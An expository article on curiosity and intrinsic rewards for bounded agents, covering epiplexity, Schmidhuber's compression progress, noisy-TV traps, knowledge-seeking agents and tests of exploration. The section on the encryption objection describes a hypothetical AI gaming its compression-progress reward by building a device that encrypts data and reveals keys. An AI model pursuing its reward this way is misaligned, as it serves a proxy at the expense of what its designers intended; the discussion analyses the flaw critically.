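The first term is the number of bits the agent must learn about the environment ℰ to identify the target. The second is the average squared shortfall in reward compared with the best action A*. The designer sets β, which determines how much a shortfall matters.

Settling for a good option can take much less information than finding the best one. If there are 250 options, each equally likely to be the best, identifying the best takes log₂ 250, or about 8 bits. Settling for any one of the best 25 takes only log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. With a million options, finding the best takes about 20 bits, but finding one in the top tenth still takes about 3.3.

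Arumugam and Van Roy tested the agent on simulated slot machines with unknown average payouts. They compared it with Thompson sampling, a standard method that picks each option with the probability that it is the best one. Thompson sampling wastes time on untested options when there are many. With a moderate β, the agent settled on a good option in fewer steps than it would have needed to find the best. At some settings, it also found the best option faster than Thompson sampling did. The method reduces the number of trials but not the amount of computation, because the agent has to recompute its target at every step. It also assumes that the machines never change.

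### Learning from data already in hand

A bounded agent can also learn without observing anything new, although classical information theory seems to rule this out, because processing data can never add information to it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traces this apparent conflict to the assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. Its example is AlphaZero, a program that was given only the rules of chess and reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. The rules determine the best move in every position, so an agent with unlimited computing power that knew them would learn nothing by playing. AlphaZero's computing power was limited, and after thousands of hours of computation its network held megabytes of new knowledge.

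Finzi and colleagues measure what such an observer can learn as follows. Among all the programs that run within a time limit T, find the program P* that gives the shortest total description of the data X, counting both the program itself and the bits needed to specify the data with its help:

P* = the program P that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The length of P* is the "epiplexity" of the data, the amount of structure that an observer with that time limit can find. The remaining bits, E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], measure what looks random to that observer. The same data can therefore look random to one observer and orderly to another with more time.

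In one experiment, neural networks were trained to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates of a simple rule. Each cell is on or off, and its next state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Under rule 15, the networks quickly learned all there was to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress because they could not tell the result from noise. Under rule 54, they kept improving slowly and learned a great deal of structure. The three rules are equally short, and an observer without computational limits could run any of them.

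A limited observer may need to know more than an unlimited one. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that also follows a simple rule, small patterns called gliders travel across the grid and collide with other patterns. An observer without enough computing power to run the rule step by step can still predict a good deal by learning the patterns and how they interact, but this takes a longer description than the rule does. Finzi and colleagues found something similar with rule 54. Networks with little computing power learned more patterns as that power increased. Above a certain level, a network that worked through the steps one at a time did better, and the amount of structure it needed fell abruptly.

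This is the strongest support for the idea that limits create things to learn, but Finzi and colleagues consider it unusual. With natural data such as text, they expect more computing power to reveal more structure at any realistic budget. Limited memory can hinder learning even more. They cite Ran Raz's proof that a learner with too little memory needs exponentially many examples to learn parity, a rule that depends only on whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even.

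Epiplexity doesn't take an agent's goals into account, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the structure learned will help with a given task, though it sometimes does. Networks that learned chess games with the final position first and the moves afterwards, which is the harder order, absorbed more structure than networks that saw the moves first. After further training, they matched those networks on chess puzzles and were better at judging who was ahead. Over 99 per cent of the information in a large set of small images was noise to the networks that Finzi and colleagues trained, so an agent that valued every bit equally would fill its memory with unpredictable pixels.

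### Does exploration die away?

In a 2009 essay on boredom, Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted how an agent with a simple terminal goal, such as an AI that wants only to make paperclips, would divide its resources between finding better methods and using them. Early on, it would put a lot of resources into the search. As returns diminished, it would spend less time thinking and more time making paperclips, always by the best method it had found so far, and the repetition would never bore it. Yudkowsky thinks people are different because they want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake.

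The break-even case supports the main part of this prediction. If the known option gives a reward of k, where k is at least 0.5, trying the unknown option lowers the expected reward by k − 0.5 on that trial and raises it by (1 − k)²/2 on each later use.

| Known option pays | Cost of a trial | Gain per later use | Later uses needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 1.25 |
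| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.045 | 4.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.005 | 80 |

As an agent finds better options, it needs more future chances to use a new discovery for another trial to be worthwhile, but it has fewer chances left. Yudkowsky wonders whether people become more tolerant of repetition with age because they have fewer chances left to use what they discover.

If an agent has 100 uses ahead of it and plenty of untried options of the same kind, it should keep trying new ones until it finds one with a reward of about 0.91, then never explore again. This takes about ten trials on average. With 1,000 uses, it should keep trying until it finds a reward of about 0.97, which takes about thirty. The number of trials grows roughly as the square root of the agent's lifetime. A very long-lived agent would therefore explore a great deal, but only for a tiny fraction of its life, and in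 a world with a million options it would leave nearly all of them untried.

These results depend on payoffs being capped at 1. If payoffs follow an exponential distribution, where large ones are rare but have no upper limit, an agent with 1,000 uses should make about 170 trials. The agent still explores first and then stops, but exploration takes up much more of its life.

Now suppose the world changes, so that the untried option in the original example gets a new random payoff from time to time, and the agent can tell when this happens. The arithmetic is the same as for forgetting. If the chance of a change between uses is one in ten, the agent should try the option again after every change, so about one use in ten will be a trial for as long as the agent lasts. If the chance is one in two, what it learns goes out of date too quickly, and it should stay with the option that pays 0.6. If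 it can't tell when the payoff has changed, it also has to devote some uses to checking.

Yudkowsky's forecast that exploration will dwindle holds in a stable world but fails in one that changes at a moderate pace. His point about boredom holds in both. The agent returns to an option because its payoff may have changed, and if nothing ever changed, it could repeat the same action a million times without any reason to stop.

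## What is compression progress?

Compression progress is the number of bits by which an agent shortens its description of the past. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on artificial curiosity since 1990, uses it as a reward for learning. He designs agents that receive an intrinsic reward while they are learning and can get bored, because the reward stops when the learning stops. In the best-known version of his design, that reward is compression progress.

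### Models as short descriptions

Suppose the parcel robot passes a light once a minute and records a 1 if it is on and a 0 if it is off. After 1,000 minutes the record reads 010101 and so on. Stored bit by bit, it takes 1,000 bits. A program that writes "01" five hundred times reproduces it exactly and takes about 50 bits, depending on the programming language. The program is also a model of the light, because it can run past the end of the record and predict the next bit.

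Most regularities have exceptions. If the light had the wrong value in ten of the 1,000 minutes, the robot could keep the program and add a list of those ten minutes. Each entry takes about 10 bits, so the whole description comes to about 150 bits. Both parts have to count, because a robot that counted only the exceptions could copy the entire record into its program and save nothing, while one that counted only the program would do best with an empty program. The minimum description length principle is to choose the model that makes the sum smallest. The epiplexity measure of Finzi and colleagues uses the same sum with a time limit.

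A model can also save bits when it can't predict individual events. The best possible code uses log₂(1/p) bits for an event to which the model gives probability p. If a lift breaks down at random on one day in ten, a working day takes 0.15 bits to record and a breakdown takes 3.3. A record of 1,000 days then takes about 470 bits, even though the robot can't predict when the lift will break down.

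*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) describes physics as an example of compression progress. Newton's law of gravity is short, and it shortens the description of a vast number of observations of falling objects. Einstein's general relativity shortened that description further by accounting for many of the observations that deviated from Newton's predictions. A short description of past observations usually works because it captures a pattern that repeats, so it also tends to help predict future ones.

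No general method can find the shortest program that produces a given set of data, so physicists and robots have to improve their descriptions step by step. An agent that could find the shortest description immediately would never make compression progress, so only agents with limits can receive this reward.

### From error to improvement

Schmidhuber's first curious system, in 1990, used a neural network to predict its next sensory inputs from earlier inputs and actions. Its intrinsic reward was proportional to the network's error, on the assumption that the network would improve wherever it was doing badly. This assumption fails for coin flips, because a robot that guesses them is wrong about half the time, however long it watches. The robot therefore gets more reward from a coin than from anything it could learn to predict.

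In 1991, Schmidhuber changed the reward from the prediction error to the improvement in predictions. One network made the predictions, and a second learned to forecast how much the first would change. Noise pushed the first network in different directions but changed it little in the long run, and the second network could learn this. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then steered the system towards whatever the second network forecast would change the first most. In a 1997 version, two opposing programs proposed experiments and bet against each other on the results, so each could win only by predicting a result that the other got wrong.

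The 2008 paper generalises the idea from predictors to anything that compresses. It gives four steps:

1. Store everything: the whole history of actions, observations and rewards. Schmidhuber estimates that half the capacity of a human brain could hold a lifetime of sensory input at about 100,000 bits per second, roughly enough for a film of reasonable resolution.
2. Spend some computing time on finding shorter descriptions of that history.
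3. Whenever the description gets shorter, generate an intrinsic reward in proportion to the number of bits saved.
4. Use reinforcement learning to choose actions that maximise expected reward, including this intrinsic reward.

In the simplest form of the formula in the paper's appendix, the intrinsic reward is

rᵢₙₜ(t + 1) = C(p(t), h(≤ t + 1)) − C(p(t + 1), h(≤ t + 1))

where h(≤ t + 1) is the history up to time t + 1, p(t) and p(t + 1) are the old and new models, and C is the length of the history's description under a given model. Because both models have to describe the same history, the agent earns nothing just for adding easy data to its record. The table applies the formula to four things the robot might watch for 1,000 minutes.

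| What the robot watches | Bits under the old model | Bits under the new model | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alternating light | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |
| An alternating light with ten exceptions | 1,000 | 150 | 850 |
| Coin flips | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| An alternating light it already understands | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The last two rows are Schmidhuber's two kinds of boredom. A camera in a dark room soon produces a completely predictable record. A camera pointed at white noise produces a record that is full of information in the standard mathematical sense, since every bit is a surprise, but that no model can shorten. His agent can make no progress on either record, and it also loses interest in patterns it could learn if the same effort would save more bits elsewhere.

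The same data can look random to one agent and orderly to another, so a more capable agent can be curious about data that bores a simpler one. The first 1,000 binary digits of π look like coin flips to a robot that only counts how often one digit follows another, but a robot that can search through programs might find a program that calculates them and get a reward of several hundred bits. The more capable robot also gets bored sooner with an alternating light.

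Schmidhuber thinks the same principle explains much of human curiosity, art and humour. People tire of a song they have just heard ten times, but they may also dislike one whose rhythm and harmony are completely strange to them. When he learned to juggle, he noticed himself grinning in the mirror each time he improved. He acknowledges that this evidence is anecdotal and suggests experiments to test whether people's enjoyment peaks when their predictions are improving fastest and vanishes when the predictions are perfect.

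The formula is hard to apply in a working agent. To calculate one reward, the agent has to describe its entire history twice, once with each model, and by then it may have taken thousands of further actions. Its learning algorithm then has to work out which action led to the discovery. C can measure length alone, or length plus the logarithm of the running time, in which case making a model twice as fast counts as much as shortening it by one bit.

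The paper presents the drive as a tool useful enough to build into limited agents. It assumes that explaining the past is good for an agent and sets aside the possibility that curiosity could do harm.

### The encryption objection

Schmidhuber spoke about the theory at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. Yudkowsky, who was in the audience, recalls in *AI Alignment*, a 2016 talk transcript from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that Schmidhuber proposed increasing the compression of environmental data as the one goal an AI needs, because it would lead the AI to do science and make art. Yudkowsky says he replied that an AI could score far higher by building something that encrypts streams of ones and zeros and then reveals the key.

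Suppose the robot builds a device that encrypts the alternating stream with a random 128-bit key and keeps the key hidden. The robot sees 1,000 bits that it can't tell from coin flips, so it has to store all 1,000. Then the device displays the key. The robot can now describe the stream with the 50-bit program and the 128-bit key, or 178 bits in all, so its reward is 822. The device picks a new key and starts again. From the second round on, the robot can reuse its description of the pattern, so the reward is slightly larger. If the stream is a million bits long, the key is still 128 bits and the reward is almost a million.

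No real science produces compression progress like this, since a physicist can discover gravity only once. Yudkowsky says that the device "really maxes out" the goal. Nobody has proved that, but the objection holds if the device merely produces more compression progress than science and art do. He uses it to illustrate a general difficulty. Someone who asks what a goal would lead to tends to think of examples they already approve of, while a capable AI searches through options that would never occur to them.

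People enjoy something similar in detective stories, which present a series of puzzling facts and then reveal the one that explains them all. But readers care about murders and motives, and few would read a thousand random digits to learn the password.

Moshe Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, discusses a case that he credits to Steve Rayhawk. A pseudorandom number generator is a short program that expands a secret number, the seed, into a long sequence that appears random. In Rayhawk's case, it expands a seed of n bits into a sequence of 2ⁿ bits. An agent that stores the sequence and then looks up the seed makes enormous compression progress, but most people would find this very uninteresting.

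Whether this works depends on how the agent measures description length and which programs it can find. Looks points out that if running time doesn't count, the agent never needed the seed. It could store a short piece of the sequence and a program that tries every seed until one reproduces that piece. This description is about as short as the seed itself. If the logarithm of the running time counts, he calculates that learning the seed saves only about log n bits, because an agent with time to write out 2ⁿ bits has nearly enough time to try all 2ⁿ seeds.

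Yudkowsky's device can use a much shorter stream, which makes the problem worse. A program that searched for the 128-bit key would need around 2¹²⁸ steps, so by the measure that includes running time, revealing the key saves about 120 bits even compared with that program. No real robot could run the search to check that it works, so a robot has to store 1,000 bits until it sees the key, and can then earn the full reward of 822. The objection therefore applies to exactly the agents the drive is meant for, which lack the computing power to break the code themselves.

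It is less certain that the robot can earn the reward repeatedly, because that depends on what counts as the old model. The formula compares the two models on a history that already includes the key. If the old model is just the description the robot had stored, it encodes the key as 128 more random bits, and the reward is even larger than 822. But if the old model is a general method of compression that already includes using a key to decode an earlier stream, it shortens the new record without improving, and the second round earns nothing. The robot would then need a new kind of cipher for each reward.

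Schmidhuber's definitions seem to allow both readings. The second weakens the objection but removes much of the reward for ordinary learning. A robot that already had a good method for mapping buildings would get no reward for mapping a new one.

Looks instead suggests weighting compression progress by the importance of the data. Pseudorandom sequences would get a weight of zero, while books and pictures of faces would count. This is closer to how people behave, but the designer must decide in advance what is worth understanding. The robot could also get around the weights by encrypting pictures of faces.

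Schmidhuber's 2008 paper adds the intrinsic reward to the task reward, which is another possible defence, but it helps only if the two are on a suitable scale. Suppose a delivery takes ten minutes and earns 1, and each bit saved earns 0.001. If the device reveals a key every minute, the robot earns more than 8 from it in the time of one delivery. Cutting the reward per bit to a hundredth would get the parcels delivered, but it would also shrink the reward for exploring the building.

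Jürgen Schmidhuber doesn't discuss the encryption objection in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, a 2011 email interview. Asked whether it is important to make AI provably friendly, he answers that attempts to ensure that all AIs are friendly "seem doomed", because once the recipe for a self-improving AI is public, users will give such systems many different goals. He is predicting which goals AIs will have and doesn't defend compression progress as a good one. The problem with the device would remain even if only one such AI existed.

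Looks's second criticism concerns people more than machines. An agent that discounts future rewards exponentially, by a fixed factor per step, never changes its preference between two rewards as they get closer. People and many animals discount hyperbolically, valuing a reward r that is t steps away at roughly r/(1 + t). Suppose someone can take a reward of 10 or wait one more step for 15. Ten steps before the choice, the 10 is worth 0.91 and the 15 is worth 1.25, so they plan to wait. When the moment comes, the 10 is worth 10 and the 15 only 7.5, so they take the 10. In the same way, a reader may plan to savour a detective story but then skip to the last page. Looks argues that people therefore prefer experiences that prevent them from using up the progress too early, even if they make less progress in total. An artificial agent that discounts exponentially wouldn't have this problem, so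 his point counts against compression progress as a full account of human taste but not as a design for a robot.

### Forecasting progress

The robot learns how many bits it has saved only after it has done the work, but it has to decide beforehand whether to spend the afternoon studying the light, the coin or the strange noises in the lift shaft. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, argue that an agent needs to forecast its progress, and that this forecast is closer to what people mean when they call something interesting.

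The robot could learn to make such forecasts from experience, as the second network did in 1991, but it would have trouble getting good training data. The robot may have to study for a full period to find out how much it can learn from one subject. When its model does improve, it may not be able to tell which of thousands of observations were responsible. What it learns from this data also goes out of date, because an interesting subject becomes boring once the robot has understood it.

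Herrmann and Schmidhuber ask whether an agent can forecast its progress on a subject from its record of past progress alone. An agent can compress one long string with increasingly complex models. Each model narrows the string down to a set of possibilities, and further bits identify which one it is. Making the model one bit longer can always halve the set, which saves one of those further bits and leaves the total length unchanged. The agent is memorising when it lengthens the model this way, and it makes a discovery when a longer model reduces the total.

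Suppose the agent has tried models of up to t bits and made its last discovery with a model of m bits. The distance t − m is the stagnation length. Under two of the three assumptions they examine about where strings come from, the probability of another discovery is approximately

2⁻⁽ᵗ⁻ᵐ⁾

apart from a correction that depends on the length of the string. Another ten bits of stagnation therefore make a discovery about a thousand times less likely. The size and number of past discoveries hardly matter compared with how recent the last one was. Many practical systems instead choose what to study mainly by how large their latest improvement was.

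How much compression progress an agent should expect depends strongly on its prior, meaning its assumption about how strings arise. The length prior treats a string as typed at random, while the algorithmic prior treats it as the output of a program typed at random. Suppose the agent's best description is 500 bits long and it has tried models of up to 100 bits. If there is another discovery to make, the expected final saving is about 2 bits under the length prior. Under the algorithmic prior it is about 200 bits, because the description is expected to end up about halfway between 500 and 100 bits. A discovery is also about 400 times more likely under the algorithmic prior, so the expected progress overall is about 40,000 times greater.

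The third assumption, the speed prior, also assigns lower probability to strings that take longer to compute. An agent with this prior should expect almost no further progress, because any better description would probably have been quick enough to find already. Two agents with the same record but different priors can therefore disagree about whether to continue, even if both reason correctly. For the parcel robot, the algorithmic prior seems more realistic than the length prior, because a building in which every floor has the same plan is more like the output of a short program than like random typing.

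These results assume running times that no physical computer could reach, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber also tested the idea by brute force, running about 2.5 billion short programs for up to 100,000 steps each. They used three simple systems that can in principle carry out any computation. One was a row of cells like those in Finzi and colleagues' experiments, but with a different rule. For strings that several programs could produce, they compared the time since the last improvement with the amount of improvement still to be found. Recent progress again predicted further progress, most strongly under the algorithmic prior. Under the speed prior, the prospects for further progress were less poor than in the theory, especially for the row of cells, where almost nothing interesting happens in the first few steps.

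This kind of forecast doesn't stop the robot from returning to the encryption device. In this account, the most interesting new object is one that makes the agent's earlier experience easier to describe, and a revealed key does that. A robot that ranked subjects by their most recent progress would also keep returning to a device that had just produced a breakthrough.

The rule about recent progress may be wrong for some of the subjects most worth studying. Biology and the weather seem to have regularities at every scale, and each discovery leads to new puzzles. Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect that for such subjects a long history of discoveries would be a better sign of further progress than recent discoveries, and that a long steady run would be unlikely to end abruptly. None of their three priors has this property, and they leave open how to define one that does. An agent that relied on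 the rule would abandon such a subject after one long period without progress, even if many discoveries remained.

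## How do other measures of curiosity differ, and where do they fail?

Because compression progress is hard to calculate, most working systems use simpler intrinsic rewards, based on how new, surprising or informative an observation is, or on how much control the agent has in its current state. These rewards are often similar for an unfamiliar door but can be very different for a television showing random static.

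### Six measures

The simplest measure counts visits. A common form of the reward is

r = 1/√N

where N is the number of times the agent has now been in that place. The parcel robot earns 1 for its first visit to a room and 0.1 for its hundredth. Counting works for rooms but not for camera images, because a robot hardly ever sees exactly the same image twice. In 2016, Marc Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a "pseudo-count", which they worked out from how much a predictor's probability for an image rises after it sees the image again.

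Prediction error rewards the agent for being wrong. If the agent's model gave probability q(o) to what it then observed, one version of the reward is

r = −log₂ q(o)

which is also called surprise. Suppose the robot thinks there is one chance in ten that the strange door hides a shortcut. It earns 3.3 bits if it finds the shortcut and 0.15 bits if it finds a cupboard. Other versions use the distance between the predicted observation and the real one.

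Learning progress rewards the agent for becoming less wrong. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write its one-step form as

r = e(old model) − e(new model)

where e is the prediction error on the latest observation, before and after the model learns from it. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner used a smoother version in robots in 2007, comparing average errors over longer periods. If the parcel robot's estimates of how far it slides on a wet floor were off by 50 cm last week and are off by 20 cm this week, its progress is 30 cm. Compression progress is a close relative that scores the model on the whole history instead of on recent errors.

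Information gain measures how far an observation shifts the agent's beliefs about how the world works. If p(w) is the probability of world w beforehand and p(w|o) is its probability after observation o, the gain is

r = Σ_w p(w|o) log₂ [p(w|o) / p(w)]

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new beliefs and the old ones. Behind the strange door, the information gain equals the surprise, because what is there is fixed and the robot only has to find it out. The average is 0.47 bits. The two measures differ when chance affects what the agent sees. On average,

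information gain = H(o) − H(o|w)

where H(o) is the surprise the agent expects and H(o|w) is the surprise that would remain even if it knew exactly how the world worked. For a fair coin, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero.

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. As Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, explain it, an agent's actions are like a signal sent into the world, and what it observes later is the signal it receives. Empowerment is the largest number of bits that can get through:

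E(s) = max I(a₁, …, aₙ; s′ | s)

Here s is the present state, s′ is the state after n actions, I is the mutual information between the actions and s′, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in n actions (Schneider, Krug and colleagues, 2025, *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*). A robot on an open floor that can move one square in four directions or wait can reach five squares in one step, which gives it 2.3 bits. In a dead end it can reach two, which gives it 1 bit. When n is large, empowerment can be nearly the same everywhere and give the agent little guidance. This happened in a small grid that Schneider and colleagues tested, where 32 steps were enough to reach most squares from anywhere.

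The last measure comes from active inference, a theory of perception and action that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues developed. An agent chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy, which in one common form is

G = −E[log₂ P(o)] − E[information gain]

P(o) is a probability that represents how strongly the agent prefers observation o, so the first term is lower when the plan serves those preferences better. The second, "epistemic" term is expected information gain, usually about hidden facts such as whether someone is in her office. Both terms are on the same scale, so a robot that can gain 0.47 bits by opening the door will open it unless the detour raises the first term by more than 0.47 bits. The epistemic term is the same whether the robot has one parcel left or a thousand, although the value of the shortcut depended on how many were left.

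*Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020) defends rewarding information gain in general because knowledge may become useful later, in the present task or another. That is reasonable, but none of the six measures depends on whether the knowledge proves useful, so each can reward something useless.

| Measure | What earns the most | A useless thing that earns reward |
|---|---|---|
| Visit counts | Places the agent has been to least | The last of a thousand identical cupboards |
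| Prediction error | Observations the model predicts badly | Static on a screen |
| Learning progress | Subjects where errors are falling fastest | Practice at predicting a cartoon in the lobby |
| Information gain | Observations that change beliefs most | The colour of a wall in a sealed room |
| Empowerment | Positions with many outcomes within reach | Waiting at a junction the agent already knows |
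| Epistemic term | The same as information gain | The same wall, if the detour is short |

### The noisy TV

The best-known failure is the noisy TV, which traps an agent the same way coin flips trap Schmidhuber's first curious system. If a television in the lobby is showing static, a robot rewarded for prediction error stays in front of it, because the static gives more reward than any corridor the robot could learn. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) credits the white-noise screen example to Schmidhuber.

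*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested the idea by putting a television in a simulated maze. The television changed channel at random when the agent took a particular action, and it slowed the agents' learning considerably. Even an agent with a perfect model would have had this problem, because its expected reward for each step would equal the entropy of that step. An orderly process can also be unpredictable to a particular agent if the agent has a weak learning algorithm, too simple a model or only a partial view, so bounded agents face this problem more often than ideal ones do.

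One fix is to have the agent predict only the features of the scene that its actions can affect. The agent then ignores a television it cannot control, but not one it can control with a remote, because pressing the button changes the picture. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) treats the two cases as separate kinds of noise, and *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes how this fix failed in practice when the agent had a remote control.

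An older fix, from Schmidhuber, is to reward learning progress instead of error. Bhaskara and Wang tested it in a grid of 900 cells, each of which showed the agent a picture of 200 black or white pixels. In one half of the grid, each cell always showed the same picture, and in the other half, every visit produced fresh static. After 35,000 steps, they measured the model's error in predicting the pictures in the learnable half. Guessing grey for every pixel would give an error of 7.07.

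| Intrinsic reward | Average final error |
|---|---|
| Error above the estimated noise level | 1.86 |
| Random network distillation, given the agent's position | 2.22 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| Random network distillation, given the picture | 6.84 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |

The agent rewarded for prediction error did no better than guessing grey, because it spent nearly all its time in the static. Random network distillation rewards an agent for failing to predict the output of a fixed, random neural network. Predicting that output gets easier as an input becomes familiar. The method worked when the input was the agent's position but failed when it was the picture, because static never becomes familiar.

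One-step learning progress partly avoided the trap but still did slightly worse than wandering at random. A single frame gives a poor estimate of how much of the error is noise. Learning from a frame of static also makes the model slightly better at that frame, so the agent gets a small reward for "progress". Bhaskara and Wang's method, at the top of the table, trains a second network to estimate the error that will remain however long the model learns, and rewards only the error above that level. The formula for average information gain has the same structure, since it also subtracts the surprise the agent could never remove. The second network's estimate came within 5 per cent of the true noise level by step 400, long before the model had learned the pictures.

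The comparison covers one small grid and five runs per method. Random movement is also unusually good there, because no walls stop the agent from drifting into the learnable half. But the results do show that an agent with a curiosity drive can do worse than one without.

### Agents that seek only knowledge

Information gain deals with static more directly. *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) defines an agent whose only goal is to gain as much information as possible about which world it is in. The agent has no task reward, so it never has to trade off exploration against exploitation.

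The agent starts with a list of hypotheses about its environment, each with a probability, and updates them by Bayes' rule. *AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis by John Aslanides, derives the information it expects from its next observation:

expected gain = Σ_ν w(ν) KL(ν ‖ ξ)

Here w(ν) is the probability of hypothesis ν, ξ is the agent's overall forecast, which averages the forecasts of all the hypotheses, and KL is the divergence between ν's forecast and ξ. An action is informative when the hypotheses predict different outcomes. Suppose the parcel robot thinks two floor plans are equally likely, and a corridor leads to the lift in one and to a wall in the other. Walking down the corridor gains 1 bit. If both plans predict the same static on the lobby television, their forecasts match the overall forecast and the gain from watching is zero.

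If the robot were unsure whether the static had slightly more white pixels than black, it would have a reason to watch, but only until it found out. A robot choosing among 16 equally likely hypotheses expects to gain at most 4 bits of information about which one is true, however long it watches, whereas a robot rewarded for prediction error would keep getting reward from the static forever.

An earlier version lacked this protection. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), Orseau explains that the agent he and Mark Ring described in 2011 worked only in deterministic environments and might stare at a detuned television for ever. If every hypothesis is deterministic, each one predicts a definite sequence of pixels, so every new frame rules some out and looks like knowledge. Allowing hypotheses that include chance prevents the agent from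 mistaking noise for knowledge. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) makes a similar comparison with an agent that maximises entropy instead of information gain and is also distracted by noise.

Orseau and colleagues prove that their agent learns to predict the results even of actions it doesn't take. It also avoids inescapable traps. An agent that aimed only to predict its future well might jump into a pit where every observation was the same. Their agent gives the pit no value because it would learn nothing there.

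The agent is an ideal that nobody can build exactly. In the case that interests Orseau and colleagues most, its hypotheses are all the environments that a computer program could produce. Each is weighted by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and no general method can find those lengths. The agent also can't always finish learning. *AIXIjs* gives the example of a hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. The agent can't rule this out before Tuesday, and similar hypotheses about later dates will still remain after that.

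### A stricter test of exploration

An agent that ignores static could still miss something important that it had only one chance to learn. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, ask whether an agent that maximises its intrinsic reward gets the best evidence available.

This approach compares exploration policies by whether the history from one can be used to simulate the history from another. Suppose one robot has explored the east wing of a building and another the west wing. If someone who knew nothing else about the building could use the first robot's records and some dice to produce records just like those the second robot would have brought back, the first robot has missed nothing that the second one learned. If the reverse is impossible, the first robot has explored strictly better.

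More exactly, a "world" is one possible way for the environment to respond to actions. Let E_w be the distribution of histories that one policy produces in world w, and T_w the distribution that another policy would produce. The error in reproducing the second from the first is

δ(E, T) = min_G max_w d(G(E_w), T_w)

where G is any rule, possibly a random one, for turning one history into another, and d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. The same rule must work in every world, and it isn't told which world is the real one. Policy π explores at least as well as policy ρ if, for every finite length of ρ's history, the error can be made as small as one likes by letting π run long enough.

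This criterion extends Blackwell's ordering of evidence from single observations to policies, and it still relates evidence to the payoffs of decisions. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, replacing the real history with a reproduction whose error is δ lowers the best expected payoff by at most δ. The criterion can therefore rank some policies without reference to any goal.

### The alarm

Viteri and colleagues then build an environment in which many intrinsic rewards lead to the wrong choice. A machine has an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent permanently picks one of two modes. In inspection mode, the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then turns its display off. In play mode, the machine doesn't reveal this, but the display stays on and shows a digit after each button press. The digit depends on the button and a randomly chosen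 colour, following a known rule that is the same in every world, so the agent can't learn anything from it. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

An agent that inspects can reproduce everything a playing agent would see. It copies its own record of the alarm, works out the digits from the rule and tosses a coin for the colours. But a playing agent can't reproduce the result of the inspection, because however long the alarm has been silent, the history so far is the same in a world where it never rings as in one where it rings tomorrow. Any guessing rule must give each answer with the same probability in both worlds, so it is wrong at least half the time in one of them. The error is therefore ½ for an agent that always plays, and (1 − s)/2 for one that inspects with probability s.

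Agents that maximise the following rewards all choose to play:

- **Visit counts.** A dark display shows the same thing again and again, while an active one keeps producing several different labels. Over 10,000 steps, an inspecting agent can earn at most 202 from the count bonus that Viteri and colleagues use, and a playing agent can earn at least 278. They prove that playing is best for any horizon of 64 steps or more.
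- **Surprise.** The random colour is worth 1 bit every time, for ever, although the agent knows the rule that produces it.
- **Empowerment.** The agent can change the digit on an active display but not on a dark one, so playing keeps one bit of influence available at every display step.

Discounting doesn't help. However patient the agent is, it still plays if it maximises discounted surprise or empowerment.

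Information gain leads the agent to inspect, at least when it discounts the future or has a fixed deadline. Three other rewards for changes in belief do the same. The Brier reward sums the squared change in probability over all worlds, another sums the absolute change, and the Hellinger reward sums the squared change in the square root of the probability.

The absolute and Hellinger rewards, which Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter had also proposed, fail in a separate example. Sixteen equally likely worlds differ in four hidden bits. One action reveals all four bits at once. The other reveals three of them, one at a time, and never the fourth. Under the absolute reward, each bit learned separately earns 1, because the probability of half the remaining worlds drops to zero and that of the other half doubles. Three bits learned in turn therefore earn 3, and all four at once earn only 1.875. The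 Hellinger reward gives 1.76 for three bits in turn and 1.5 for all four at once. An agent that maximises either reward, and doesn't discount too heavily, therefore chooses to learn three bits rather than four.

These rewards add up how far the agent's beliefs move, regardless of where they end up. Expected information gain and the Brier reward don't have this fault, because their totals over a whole history depend only on the agent's beliefs at the start and at the end. Information gain is 4 bits for the better action and 3 bits for the worse one.

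The case against compression progress is more limited. In another example, one button reveals a hidden fact about the world and the other shows a random bit. In both cases, the machine then repeats the same bit forever, and the resulting histories are equally easy to compress. If the compressor has no information about which button reveals the fact, pressing the useless button is among the best policies for at least one arrangement of the buttons. Viteri and colleagues leave open what happens when the compressor does have that information.

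### When the rewards work

Information gain also fails to distinguish playing from inspecting in the alarm environment if the agent adds it up over unlimited time without discounting. Suppose the agent gives a probability of one half to an alarm that never rings, one quarter to one that rings at the first opportunity, one eighth to one that rings at the second, and so on. Every policy then earns exactly 2 bits, because even an agent that only listens eventually becomes as certain as it likes about which alarm it has.

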